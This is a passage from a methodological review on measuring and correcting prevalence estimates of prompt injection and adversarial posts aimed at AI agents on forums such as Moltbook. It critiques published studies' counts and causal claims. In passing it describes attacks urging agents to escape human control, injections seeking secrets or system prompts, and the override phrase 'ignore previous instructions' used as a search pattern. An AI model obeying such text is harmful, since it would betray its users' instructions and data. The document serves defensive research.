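The researchers deliberately oversampled certified numbers, which made up 48% of the sample but only about 23% of all numbers. To correct for this, they weighted each sampled number by the size of its group in that paper divided by how many they had sampled from the group. Weighted recall was 34%, compared with 27/46, or 59%, from the unweighted counts. Precision was 95%.

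The prevalence of traceable numbers is then 23% × 0.95 / 0.34, or about 64%, which leaves about 36% unsupported. Unweighted rates would have put the traceable share at only 36%. Counting every uncertified number as unsupported would put the unsupported share at 77%, about twice the corrected figure. The estimate is still rough because the sample is small, and the 95% interval for recall runs from 24% to 47%.

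The same correction fails for individual agents. The program certified 76% of the numbers in papers by one OpenAI agent, astra-6. Multiplying this by 0.95 / 0.34 gives 212%, which is impossible. The program's recall for that agent must be far higher than 34%, unless its precision is very low.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that recall doesn't depend on the agent. In their labelled sample, the program had certified 50% of the traceable numbers for sol-5.6, another OpenAI agent, and 49% for all the others. But these recalls are unweighted, and the sampling would make them similar even if the true recalls were very different, because about 40% of the sampled numbers were certified by design. In the full set of papers, the program certified 63% of sol-5.6's numbers and 8% to 17% for each of seven other agents.

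In the combined labelled sample, 92% of certified numbers and 63% of uncertified ones were traceable. If those two rates held for every agent, recall would be about 71% for an agent with 63% of its numbers certified, and 16% for one with 12% certified. A sample in which 40% of the numbers were certified would show a recall of about 49% for both agents. The agents' shares of traceable numbers would be 81% and 67%, much closer together than their certified shares. The real gap could be larger, but measuring it would require weighted rates for each agent.

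### Corrections that changed findings about police work

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) measured how often UK police deal with vulnerable people. They used a small language model to label 2,977 incident logs for signs of four problems, and one person reviewed 250 text segments from the logs.

| Sign of vulnerability | Raw share of incidents | Corrected share |
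|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The correction cut the homelessness figure by more than two-thirds and moved alcohol dependence ahead of substance misuse in the ranking. The model had often labelled mentions of someone being away from home, such as a stay in a hotel or hospital, as homelessness. It had also confused drinking with drug use.

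Relins and Birks corrected for labelling errors by simulation instead of using Rogan–Gladen. The model gave each segment one of three labels: no evidence, uncertain or strong evidence. For each label, they calculated how often the reviewer kept it and how often the reviewer changed it to each of the others. They then relabelled the whole collection at random in those proportions, and repeated this 10,000 times, each time with a different resample of the reviewed segments. Like precision, these proportions describe how often a given label is right, so they apply to this collection but may not apply to another police force's logs.

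For example, the model labelled 49 incidents as strong evidence of homelessness and 241 as uncertain. The reviewer confirmed all 29 of the strong labels checked, but found evidence of homelessness in only 7 of 50 uncertain ones. A rough estimate of the number of genuine incidents is therefore 49 + 241 × 7/50, or about 83. The full simulation gave 87.

For mental ill health, the correction also added incidents that the model had missed. The reviewer found evidence in 5 of the 131 segments that the model had labelled as having none. Applying this rate to the 2,101 incidents with that label adds about 80 incidents, more than a tenth of the corrected total of 682. For homelessness, the reviewer found no misses among 171 such segments, so the simulation could not add any incidents. But even if those segments were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.7%. That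 would add some 47 incidents and raise the corrected share from 2.9% to about 4.5%.

The finding that the model overstated all four problems is more certain than the exact figures, because many of the model's errors were obvious. A second reviewer would probably have rejected the same hotel stays.

### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends mainly on where the reference labels come from. A team that can label part of its own corpus should sample flagged and unflagged posts separately and weight the results. The choice of formula then doesn't matter. If the team already has a simple random sample, it should use PPI++, or precision and recall if it wants a calculation readers can check by hand. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is better than hand labels alone only if the best λ is above one half. For a rare category, this means precision above about 50%.

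Rogan–Gladen is for teams that can't label the corpus but know r and f from similar text. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends it only when the validation data represent the target and are large enough to estimate both rates. It is also the method readers need to correct someone else's published raw share, provided the study reports r and f. A small change in f matters most when the category is rare, so in that case the team should first check f on a few hundred harmless posts from the new corpus.

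Pinterest normally reports the raw share and applies Rogan–Gladen only when the errors are large enough to matter. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting once f reaches about a tenth of the raw share. In the running example, f is 5% and a tenth of the raw share is 0.6%, so the correction is needed. Under this rule alone, the raw share from a labeller with no false positives and a recall of 30% would go uncorrected, even though it would be 70% too low. Pinterest therefore also corrects when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect.

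When measuring a share of views, the error rates must also be weighted by views. Suppose the example's labeller wrongly marks 5% of harmless posts, but those posts receive 8% of the views of harmless content. If 1% of views go to adversarial posts and recall is still 80%, the raw share of views is 8.7%. Correcting it with the unweighted f of 5% gives 5%, five times the true figure. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation sample with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and applying the same weights.

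Fiedler recommends that studies name the correction they used, report r and f, and state whether the validation labels came from the text being measured. If they also publish the four validation counts and the sampling weights, readers can recalculate the estimate with any of these methods.

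## Stating uncertainty and comparing rates

A different sample or different annotators would have given a different corrected prevalence. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would include the true value.

Four things make the estimate uncertain. Chance determines which posts are in the sample. The labeller's recall r and false positive rate f are estimated from a limited number of validation posts. Posts come in clusters from the same account or template, so a sample contains less information than the same number of independent posts would. The reference labels can also be wrong.

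The usual margin of error for a share covers only the first of these, and wrong reference labels are the hardest to include. In *Catching One in Five*, a study of a language model that checks an ordering agent, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one annotator had missed a real defect. An interval calculated from either annotator's labels does not account for errors in those labels. A team can at least repeat the calculation with each annotator's labels and report both results.

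### The delta method

The Rogan–Gladen estimate, (raw share − f) / (r − f), combines three measured numbers. The delta method works out how far an error in each one moves the result. A small rise in the raw share raises the estimate by that amount divided by r − f. A small rise in f lowers it by (1 − θ) / (r − f) times the rise, and a small rise in r lowers it by θ / (r − f) times the rise. Squaring these multipliers, multiplying each by the variance of its number and adding the results gives

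variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

Here p is the raw share of n posts, and the validation data contain m₀ harmless and m₁ adversarial posts. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives this formula for labels from language models.

In the running example, 1% of 200,000 posts are adversarial, r is 80% and f is 5%. Suppose the team measured r on 100 attacks and f on 2,000 harmless posts, all from a similar forum.

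| Source of uncertainty | Margin if it were the only source |
|---|---|
| Raw share, from 200,000 posts | ±0.14 points |
| Recall, from 100 attacks | ±0.10 points |
| False positive rate, from 2,000 harmless posts | ±1.26 points |
| All three | ±1.27 points |

The estimate is 1%, with an interval from −0.3% to 2.3%. With this method, the team can't rule out a prevalence of zero even after checking 2,100 posts by hand, although they would find about 14 attacks by reading 100 of the flagged posts.

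Running the labeller on more posts wouldn't help, since the raw share contributes almost nothing to the margin. Narrowing the margin to ±0.5 points would take more than 14,000 harmless validation posts. Splitting the validation posts evenly, with 1,050 of each kind, would widen the margin to ±1.7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, about 98% of the labels should go to harmless posts.

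A random validation sample from the forum itself is much more informative. With 2,000 such posts, the hand-labelled share alone has a margin of ±0.44 points. PPI++ narrows this only to ±0.41, calculated with the variance formula of Chen and colleagues.

The delta method fails when the validation sample contains no errors of one kind. If the labeller makes no mistakes on 200 harmless posts, the formula estimates f as zero with no uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds one correct and one incorrect label to each group before calculating, which turns 0 in 200 into 1 in 202, or 0.5%.

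### The cluster bootstrap

The delta formula also assumes that posts are independent. The bootstrap can avoid this assumption by resampling whole clusters of the existing data to imitate repeating the study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combined the bootstrap with Rogan–Gladen to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. A language model judged whether pairs of comments were similar, and the clusters were the 82 papers under review. The calculation has five steps.

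1. Draw 82 papers at random from the 82, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pool the pairs of comments from the drawn papers and calculate the raw share that the model judged similar.
3. Redraw the error rates. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so simulate 70 and 94 new judgements with those success rates.
4. Apply Rogan–Gladen to the new raw share and error rates.
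5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the limits of the interval.

| Pairs of comments from | Raw share similar | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The first row uses 19,901 pairs, but nearly all the width of its interval comes from the 94 dissimilar pairs used to measure f. The delta method gives a margin of ±4.1 points from those 94 pairs alone. The interval may still be too narrow, because step 3 treats the validation pairs as independent even though they come from only 32 papers.

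None of the validation pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the model's error rates also hold for human pairs. Its main finding, that AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do, depends little on this assumption. On pairs of AI comments, f would have to be about 15%, almost five times the measured 3.2%, to bring the AI rate down to 7.7%, the upper limit for human pairs.

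On Moltbook, the natural cluster is the account. In Jiang and colleagues' crawl, 18.6% of posts were harmful, and a flood of posts from one account, Hackerclaw, made up half of those. A bootstrap that redraws accounts omits Hackerclaw in about 37% of rounds, includes it once in another 37%, twice in 18%, and three or more times in 8%. If the labeller marked every copy as harmful, the harmful share is about 9% when Hackerclaw is omitted, 19% when it is drawn once, 26% when drawn twice, and 32% when drawn three times. The interval therefore runs from about 9% to 32%, even before counting variation among the other accounts. Redrawing individual posts would give an interval of 18.2% to 18.9%.

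Only the wide interval is appropriate for conclusions about how agents behave in general. When one account affects the rate this much, the rates with and without it are more informative than either interval.

### Estimates below zero

Rogan–Gladen gives a negative prevalence whenever the raw share is below the estimated false-positive rate, f. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For a catalogue of films, the raw rates from a judge model were between 0.6% and 2.7%. After correction, three of the four rates were negative, so Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

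Ravikumar blames the validation sample, which contained only three titles from outside the film catalogue. But the printed figures imply that the judge recognised all three, and that the cause was one mistake among the 40 genuine films. That mistake puts f at 2.5%, above three of the four raw rates. Without it, the correction would have changed nothing. The 95% interval for 1 in 40 runs from 0.4% to 13%, so this sample could not confirm or correct rates of one or two per cent.

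Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the average across studies too high. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, a team with the running example's labeller and validation data would get a negative estimate about 44% of the time. Across many such studies, the unaltered estimates would average about 0.1%, but setting the negative ones to zero would raise the average to 0.31%.

Reporting a negative estimate as 0% can also hide a mistake. Suppose a team borrows an f of 8% for a forum where the true f is 5% and the raw share is 5.75%. The estimate is −3.1%, too far below zero to be chance with a validation sample of this size. The team can tell from the negative estimate that the borrowed f is wrong, whereas 0% would suggest that the forum is safe. Researchers can cut off the interval at zero, because a negative prevalence is impossible, but they should report the original estimate beside it.

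*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative estimates to zero, so its first interval starts at 0.0%. In about 8% of redraws, the model makes at least six errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs, which puts f above the raw share of 6.0%, making the estimate negative.

### Finding nothing

When a sample of n posts contains no positives, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. If the true share is θ, the chance of finding no positives among n independent posts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit, known as the rule of three. If a sample of 500 posts contains no attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%.

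The rule also gives the number of harmless posts needed to check a precise labeller. In the Observatory Archive, 0.35% of posts matched patterns for prompt injection. To rule out that all of these matches are false, a team would have to run the patterns on about 860 random harmless posts and find no matches. If the posts contain many copies, n should be closer to the number of distinct texts.

*Catching One in Five* describes an automatic gate that labelled each of an ordering agent's conversations as failed or not. In one batch, the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the raw share is zero, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is −f, so the estimate can't be above zero whatever the true defect rate. If recall and f are both zero, the formula becomes 0/0.

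The rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on the prevalence here either, so human labels are needed to set one. The rule limits the gate's recall to 13% (3/23) and its raw share to 3% (3/100), or 3.7% by the paper's slightly more cautious formula. But the prevalence is roughly the raw share divided by recall, and recall could be arbitrarily close to zero.

The language model behind the gate flagged many of the problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks triggered the gate. Researchers who inherit such a system could use the notes as labels and validate them instead of the gate's output.

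The paper also warns that its own rough correction mixed units. On a forum, the same mistake could be correcting a share of posts with recall measured by template. Suppose the running example's 2,000 attacks come from 20 templates, and a labeller with no false positives recognises four of them. Those four account for 1,600 posts, so recall is 80% by post but 20% by template. The labeller flags 0.8% of all posts. Dividing that share by 80% gives the correct 1%, while dividing it by 20% gives 4%.

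False positive rates don't transfer between units either. If a labeller wrongly marks 5% of harmless posts and its errors are independent, a harmless account with 20 posts has a 64% chance of at least one false mark. A study that counts accounts with any flagged post needs an f measured on accounts.

### When the difference comes from the labeller

A difference between two platforms, months or topics may seem safer to report than either rate, because the labeller's errors should cancel. They often don't. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* gives the exact relation for groups A and B:

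difference in raw shares = true difference + (b_A − b_B), where b = f·(1 − θ) − (1 − r)·θ.

The quantity b is a group's raw share minus its prevalence. Three invented forums, each with a recall of 80%, show how a difference in f can look like a difference in prevalence.

| Forum | True prevalence | False positive rate | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 5% | 5.75% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 8.75% |
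| Third | 1% | 8% | 8.72% |

The second forum has five times as many attacks per post as the first, and the third has no more than the first, but the second and third have almost the same raw share. Even between the first two forums, where the error rates are equal, the ratio of raw shares is 1.5 instead of 5.

If a team knows that two forums have the same error rates, it can use one validation sample for both, and most of the uncertainty about f cancels when it calculates the difference between them. For the first two forums, the difference is 4 points, with a margin of about ±0.5 using a shared sample, compared with ±1.8 using separate samples of the same size. However, it is hard to check whether the error rates are the same.

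Fiedler's comparison of two language models, Gemma and Qwen, shows that failing to detect a difference in error rates doesn't make them equal. The models' true accuracies on mathematics questions differed by 0.3 percentage points. Fiedler measured r − f for each model's answers, and for both judges the interval for the difference between the models included zero, so using the same error rates for both models looked reasonable. But the correction based on shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen with one judge (interval 3.0 to 15.6) and 5.7 points behind with the other (1.0 to 10.6).

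Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* calculates that distinguishing false positive rates of about 20% and 30% requires 292 negative examples from each group. By a similar calculation, distinguishing 5% from 6% requires about 8,100 per group. When a category's prevalence is near 1%, that one-point difference in the false positive rate can more than double the corrected rate.

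In the same paper's main experiment, six language models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received a follow-up prompt with either a neutral request to reconsider or a confident claim that the thing existed. An automatic scorer marked responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Small samples may explain part of that range, since each rate was calculated from only 20 to 38 negative responses.

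| Method | Confident minus neutral prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | +0.113 | not given |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates for each prompt | +0.032 | −0.146 to +0.197 |
| Reference labels for all 300 matched pairs of responses | +0.070 | +0.021 to +0.118 |

The correction moved the difference in the right direction but too far, and its interval is too wide to support any conclusion. The error rates came from only 48 responses per prompt. Labelling the actual pairs gave an interval less than a third as wide. The reference labels came from another language model, so the last row shows agreement with a second model and not necessarily with people. The advice to label the items being compared, if the team has the resources, doesn't depend on whether the reference labels match people's judgments.

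Correcting with overall error rates can strengthen a false pattern. In the data of Yue and Vance, Claude Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of a discussion, while human labels showed a slight fall. The textbook correction divides the slope by r − f, about 0.46 for Haiku, which turns the false rise into 2.02 points per level. This correction works when error rates are the same at every level, because the errors then only flatten the real slope. Here the errors become more common with depth, and the division enlarges their effect too.

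The same labels change comparisons between communities. Human labels put 74 pairs of news sites in a clear order by toxicity, and Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16. High overall agreement with people wouldn't prevent this. Yue and Vance calculate that a labeller that has a kappa of 0.9 and flags the right number of comments could still report any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

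They suggest checking directly by looking for the pattern among comments that people consider harmless, where any pattern is the labeller's error. Haiku's flags on those comments rose by 1.02 points per level. A team comparing two forums could likewise run its labeller on harmless posts from each and see whether the flagged shares differ.

To compare months, the team should also keep a fixed set of posts and relabel it each month with the current version of the labeller. When Yue and Vance relabelled the same comments in a later batch, 2.4% of them changed label. Most such changes may cancel out, but if a category is rare, a small difference between the number of posts that gain the label and the number that lose it could look like a trend.

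### Do injection rates reflect platform architecture?

Keane applied the same keyword method to four sites the paper calls AI-agent platforms and found injection rates from 0.5% to 18.85%. Keane concludes that injection depends mainly on platform architecture, and that structured tool calls and clear communication boundaries protect agents on Clawk, the site with the lowest rate.

| Collection | Items | Printed injection rate | Margin from sampling items alone |
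|---|---|---|---|
| Clawk | about 10,000 | 0.5% | ±0.14 points |
| 4claw | about 5,000 | 2.51% | ±0.43 points |
| Moltbook, extended | 137,014 | 10.07% | ±0.16 points |
| Moltbook, initial | 47,735 | 18.85% | ±0.35 points |

The comparison covers only three platforms, because Moltbook appears twice. The paper's own counts give a rate of 8.8% for the initial Moltbook collection, only 1.3 points from the rate for the extended collection, so the difference between these two samples from the same architecture does not count against the conclusion. It would if all the printed rates were right, because they put the two samples 8.8 points apart, more than the gap between 4claw and the extended collection.

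Sampling error can't explain the remaining differences, but false positives could. Keane checked the keywords against a manual review of 500 items but reports no error rates for any platform. *The Substring Trap* later reported that fixing one keyword fault lowered the rate in a larger corpus from 9.87% to 1.48%. If the items this removed were harmless, the original method had a false positive rate of at least 8.5% there, enough to produce most of Moltbook's 10.07%. A similar reduction would put Moltbook at about 1.5%, below the published rate for 4claw. The fault may have inflated the other platforms' rates too, but probably not equally, because the number of accidental matches depends on a platform's vocabulary and the length of its posts.

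Clustering is just as serious. One account produced 1,137 of the injections in the initial Moltbook collection. If that account had posted the same items on Clawk, the rate there would have been about 10.7% instead of 0.5%, with no change in architecture. An interval based on accounts would be much wider than the margins in the table.

Better labels would establish whether the rates differ, and labeling a few hundred flagged and unflagged items from each platform would be a good start. But the labels wouldn't explain why the rates differ. Keane notes that the platforms also differ in moderation and in how much autonomy their agents have, and with only three platforms, no analysis can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

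### What a published rate should state

Fiedler and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* both end with reporting guidance for studies that use automatic labels. Adapting this guidance to adversarial content and extending it to cover sampling gives ten items.

1. The written definition of the category, with rules for quoted attacks and harmless tests.
2. The unit, and the numerator and denominator as counts.
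3. The dates of the crawl, its estimated coverage and anything the team filtered out.
4. The labeller, including the model version and prompt, or the full keyword list, and any threshold.
5. The raw share, whether or not the study corrects it.
6. The four validation counts, where the validation posts came from and their sampling weights.
7. Who assigned the reference labels, the table of their agreements and disagreements, and the share of posts they found ambiguous.
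8. The name of the correction and its result before any cut-off at 0% or 100%.
9. An interval, the sources of uncertainty it covers and the unit of resampling, together with the rate without the largest accounts or templates.
10. For a comparison, the validation counts for each group and an interval for the difference itself.

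## What counts can and cannot show about theories of attack

Several Moltbook studies measure how much adversarial text there is and also make claims about which tactics work, whether agents resist them and how attacks spread. Even a perfect measurement of prevalence is weak evidence for these claims, because they concern what happens after someone posts the text.

### From text to harm

An attack on an agent has to get through several stages before it does any damage, and researchers need a different record for each.

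| Stage | Record needed |
|---|---|
| An account posts the attack | The text of posts and comments |
| An agent receives it | The site's log of which agent requested which post |
| The agent takes it as an instruction | The agent's transcript, or its output with and without the attack |
| The agent acts on it | A log of the agent's actions or of the requests it sends to other servers |
| The act harms someone | The owner's files, accounts and payments before and after |

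Counting posts measures only how often attacks are posted. With view logs, researchers could also measure how often agents received them, but Moltbook's public data don't include views.

Exposure can change a great deal while the number of attacks stays the same. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, reports that on 5 February Moltbook had agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of about every four hours. A post that stays in the list of newest posts for five minutes would reach about 2% of agents that check every four hours, but 17% of those that check every half hour. A post's position on the site affects exposure even more. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes periods when spam pushed new posts off that list in under a minute, while some posts stayed near the top of the "hot" list for over 17 days.

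Harm is the hardest stage to document. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses on Moltbook and confirmed transaction histories for 3,529 of them. Those histories show that money moved, but not that a Moltbook post caused anyone to send it.

The stages combine by multiplication:

harmful acts = attack posts × readings per post × P(obey) × P(harm).

P(obey) is the chance that an agent reading the attack acts on it, and P(harm) is the chance that the act does damage. In the running example, 2,000 of 200,000 posts are attacks, and suppose agents read each attack 50 times. The prevalence is 1% whether they obey once in 1,000 readings and carry out 100 instructions, or obey once in 20 readings and carry out 5,000.

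### Does persuasion work better than direct injection?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the most effective attacks on Moltbook are philosophical appeals, such as calls for agents to free themselves from human control, rather than technical attacks such as prompt injection. A direct test would show each agent one kind of attack, with the same act requested in both, and compare how many agents in each group carried it out.

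The paper's abstract says that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, citing their shares of detected attacks (31.9% and 3.7%). These shares measure how often the detector found each tactic, not how often the tactic worked.

| | Direct injection | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Readings by agents | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents that obey | 250 | 500 |
| Success per reading | 5% | 1% |

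Persuasion is ten times as common here as direct injection and produces twice as many successes, but an agent that reads a direct injection is five times as likely to obey as one that reads a persuasion attempt.

The other evidence is that attack posts had a higher mean score (309.3) than other posts (51.3). This comparison doesn't separate persuasion from injection either, because the attack group combines all seven types and most of the detector's matches were API injection.

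Two posts could account for the whole gap in mean score between attack posts and other posts. Zhang and colleagues report mean scores of 93.5 for safety-related posts and 49.1 for the rest, which imply a mean of about 62 for all posts. The attack figures fit that mean only if about 5,600 posts are attacks, with a combined score of about 1.74 million. The site's two top posts scored 730,718 and 730,708. If both are in the attack group, the other attack posts average about 50, slightly less than the posts outside the group.

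The paper describes the four top-scoring posts as social engineering. Their scores add up to 2.77 million, so at least two of them must be missing from the group that produced the 309.3. The keyword detector apparently missed some of the posts the theory is based on.

Selecting attacks by keyword can also make them look more popular than they are, because longer posts are more likely both to match a keyword and to get a response. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words drew a comment or an upvote, compared with 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer. The comparison group also contains many cryptocurrency posts, which lower its mean score. Posts without a cryptocurrency keyword had a mean score of 96.3, so attack posts scored about three times as high as those posts, rather than six times.

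The scores are doubtful. The top score is 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found a database that allowed full read and write access to all the site's data, so an outsider could have changed the scores. The security researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) about directing an agent to register a million users. In the later crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers the same dates, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The site may have removed the highest-scoring posts or corrected their scores.

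Three of the four top posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li found that these accounts and one other had written 32% of all comments in a two-week dataset, almost all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to coordinated bot farming. This makes the posts' scores poor evidence of what independent agents found persuasive, though it doesn't prove that the accounts inflated their own scores.

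Ranking by comments supports the opposite theory. Zhang and colleagues' main example of prompt injection, the bug report about the voting system, had a score of only 522 but 9,941 comments, more than the top four posts combined.

Even a genuine upvote or comment doesn't mean that an agent complied with an attack. Zhang and colleagues classed 17.0% of replies to attack posts as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, so the comment count included more warnings than expressions of compliance. An agent may also agree in a reply and do nothing further, or obey without voting or replying.

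High scores could still matter if they led agents to post more attacks. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that an agent's next posts are no closer in content to its high-scoring posts than to its low-scoring ones. Upvotes may therefore increase how much an agent posts without making each post more likely to be an attack.

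Persuasion may well work better than injection, but these scores can't show it.

### Do agents police risky instructions?

Manik and Wang found that posts with action-inducing language drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts. They interpret this as "selective social regulation", in which agents challenge risky instructions without human oversight. If they are right, a post containing a risky instruction should draw more warnings than an otherwise similar post without one.

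The researchers used word lists to classify both posts and replies, and counted a reply as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". The post "You should never run a stranger's code" would count as action-inducing because it contains "should" and "run". The reply "Agreed, that's unsafe" would count as enforcement, although it supports the post and nobody has given a risky instruction.

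A shared topic can create the whole pattern. Suppose 10,000 posts each receive one reply.

| Topic | Posts with action words | Posts without | Replies with a warning word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 600 | 400 | 20% |
| Everything else | 1,350 | 7,650 | 2% |

Within each topic, action words make no difference to the replies. But across all topics, 7.5% of replies to posts with action words contain a warning word, compared with 2.9% of replies to other posts. The gap exists only because security posts contain more action words and also attract more talk of danger.

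Researchers could check for this by comparing posts on the same topic, or by also counting neutral security words such as "firewall" and "encryption". If these words also became more common in replies to action-inducing posts, the topic would probably explain much of the rise in warnings.

The evidence is also thin. Manik and Wang had only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, and their results section describes the difference without giving its size or a significance test. Many of the comments may also be copies, since Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of the comments in their own data exactly duplicated a template. One account that pasted the same warning under many posts could therefore have a large effect.

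Other studies disagree about whether agents enforce norms. *MoltNet* reports that agents object when others break a community's norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of norm enforcement, and their classifier labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflicts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 7.5% rate of defensive replies to attack posts, but the classifier was trained on human debates and social media. It may miss warnings such as "be careful with this", which needn't contradict anything in the post. This makes the 0.01% weak evidence against norm enforcement, and the same problem weakens the word lists as evidence for it.

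Genuine warnings would protect agents only if they arrived in time, and an agent may read a post before anyone has replied to it.

### Do attacks spread from agent to agent?

Hundreds of accounts may post the same attack because agents are infecting one another, because one person runs many accounts, or because many agents follow the same instruction file. If agents are infecting one another, those that have read the attack should be more likely to post it than similar agents that haven't.

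| Explanation | When copies appear | Which accounts post them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy what they read | After each agent's check of the site | Those that received an earlier copy |
| One operator runs the accounts | In bursts or on a schedule | Linked accounts, whether or not they read a copy |
| Agents follow a shared file | After the file appears or changes | Any that loaded the file |

Timing can sometimes rule out copying. If 100 agents each check the site every half hour at unrelated times, about three of them will check it in any given minute, so a hundred copies in a minute would point to central control. Slower growth is harder to interpret, because daily totals of 100, 200 and 400 could mean that each copy leads to more copies or that an operator keeps adding accounts.

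There is good evidence that some Moltbook accounts are under shared control. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 accounts (13.7%), such as duplicate text, numbered names and matching hours of activity. One family of numbered names included 141 accounts. Some of these signs could also arise without a common owner. In particular, agents that copy each other would produce duplicate text.

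Agents that read the same file can pick up the same catchphrase from it without copying each other. Li found the phrase "my human" and similar wording in 17.2% of posts before Moltbook's shutdown in early February and 4.4% afterwards, and traced it to the site's own instructions, which suggested posting about "your human".

Li also traced other viral themes, including hostility to humans, and found that on average 91% of the material was in top-level posts and 9% in replies. Li takes this as evidence of broadcasting rather than spread through conversation. But an agent could read an attack and repeat it in a new post, so a small share of replies doesn't rule out copying. The drop after the shutdown also doesn't prove that people were behind a theme. The phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, fell more steeply than talk of consciousness, which Li attributes to people.

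Evidence for contagion faces a similar objection. *MoltNet* found that early hostile posts in a thread increase conflict in later replies. A contentious topic could provoke both, even if no agent was responding to another's hostility.

Researchers can separate contagion from a shared cause by deciding who receives the content. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots, each with one of four reasons attached. They followed the recipients' behaviour and looked for effects on other users. The awards encouraged direct communication, but the researchers concluded that users may be resilient to simple manipulation. The experiment tested people's responses to awards, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to attacks. Researchers could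 use the same design with harmless messages in an isolated copy of an agent forum.

### What a count can establish

One verified example is enough to prove that a tactic exists. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 13 injections, on ten websites, that try to extract secrets or system prompts from AI systems, so such attempts occur outside laboratories.

A count can also set lower and upper limits on how common a tactic is. The same team confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages, or about eight per million. Missed cases could only raise that figure, so it refutes any theory that fewer than one page in a million contains an injection. Now suppose a theory predicts that 1% of a forum's posts openly ask agents for passwords. If careful readers find none in 1,000 random posts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, so the prediction fails.

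However, a count is weak evidence for a theory if the search mainly finds the kind of attack the theory predicts. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their confirmed injections contain instructions to abandon the model's current task, and conclude that attackers replace instructions directly instead of using subtle persuasion. But they found these injections by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues used different patterns and found far more social engineering than prompt injection. Attackers may behave differently in the two places, but each result also depends on what the team searched for.

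Counts can track change over time if the labeller stays fixed and the samples are comparable. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They also applied their detection method to older copies of pages that contained injections in October 2025.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages that already had an injection |
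|---|---|
| 3 months | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 65.8% |

These figures show that many injections last a long time, but not that injection became more common. The team started from pages that still had injections in October, so the figures leave out every page whose owner had already removed the injection. The same pattern would appear if the total number of injected pages had stayed constant.

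### Why finding nothing doesn't rule out hidden attacks

Suppose a forum contains n attacks and a labeller has an independent chance r of recognising each one. The probability that it finds none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If there are 100 attacks and the labeller's recall is 5%, the chance that it finds nothing is 0.6%, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against there being 100 attacks. With a recall of 0.1%, that chance is 90%. If the labeller can't recognise the attacks at all, it will find nothing whether there are none or a million, so the result is no evidence about how many there are.

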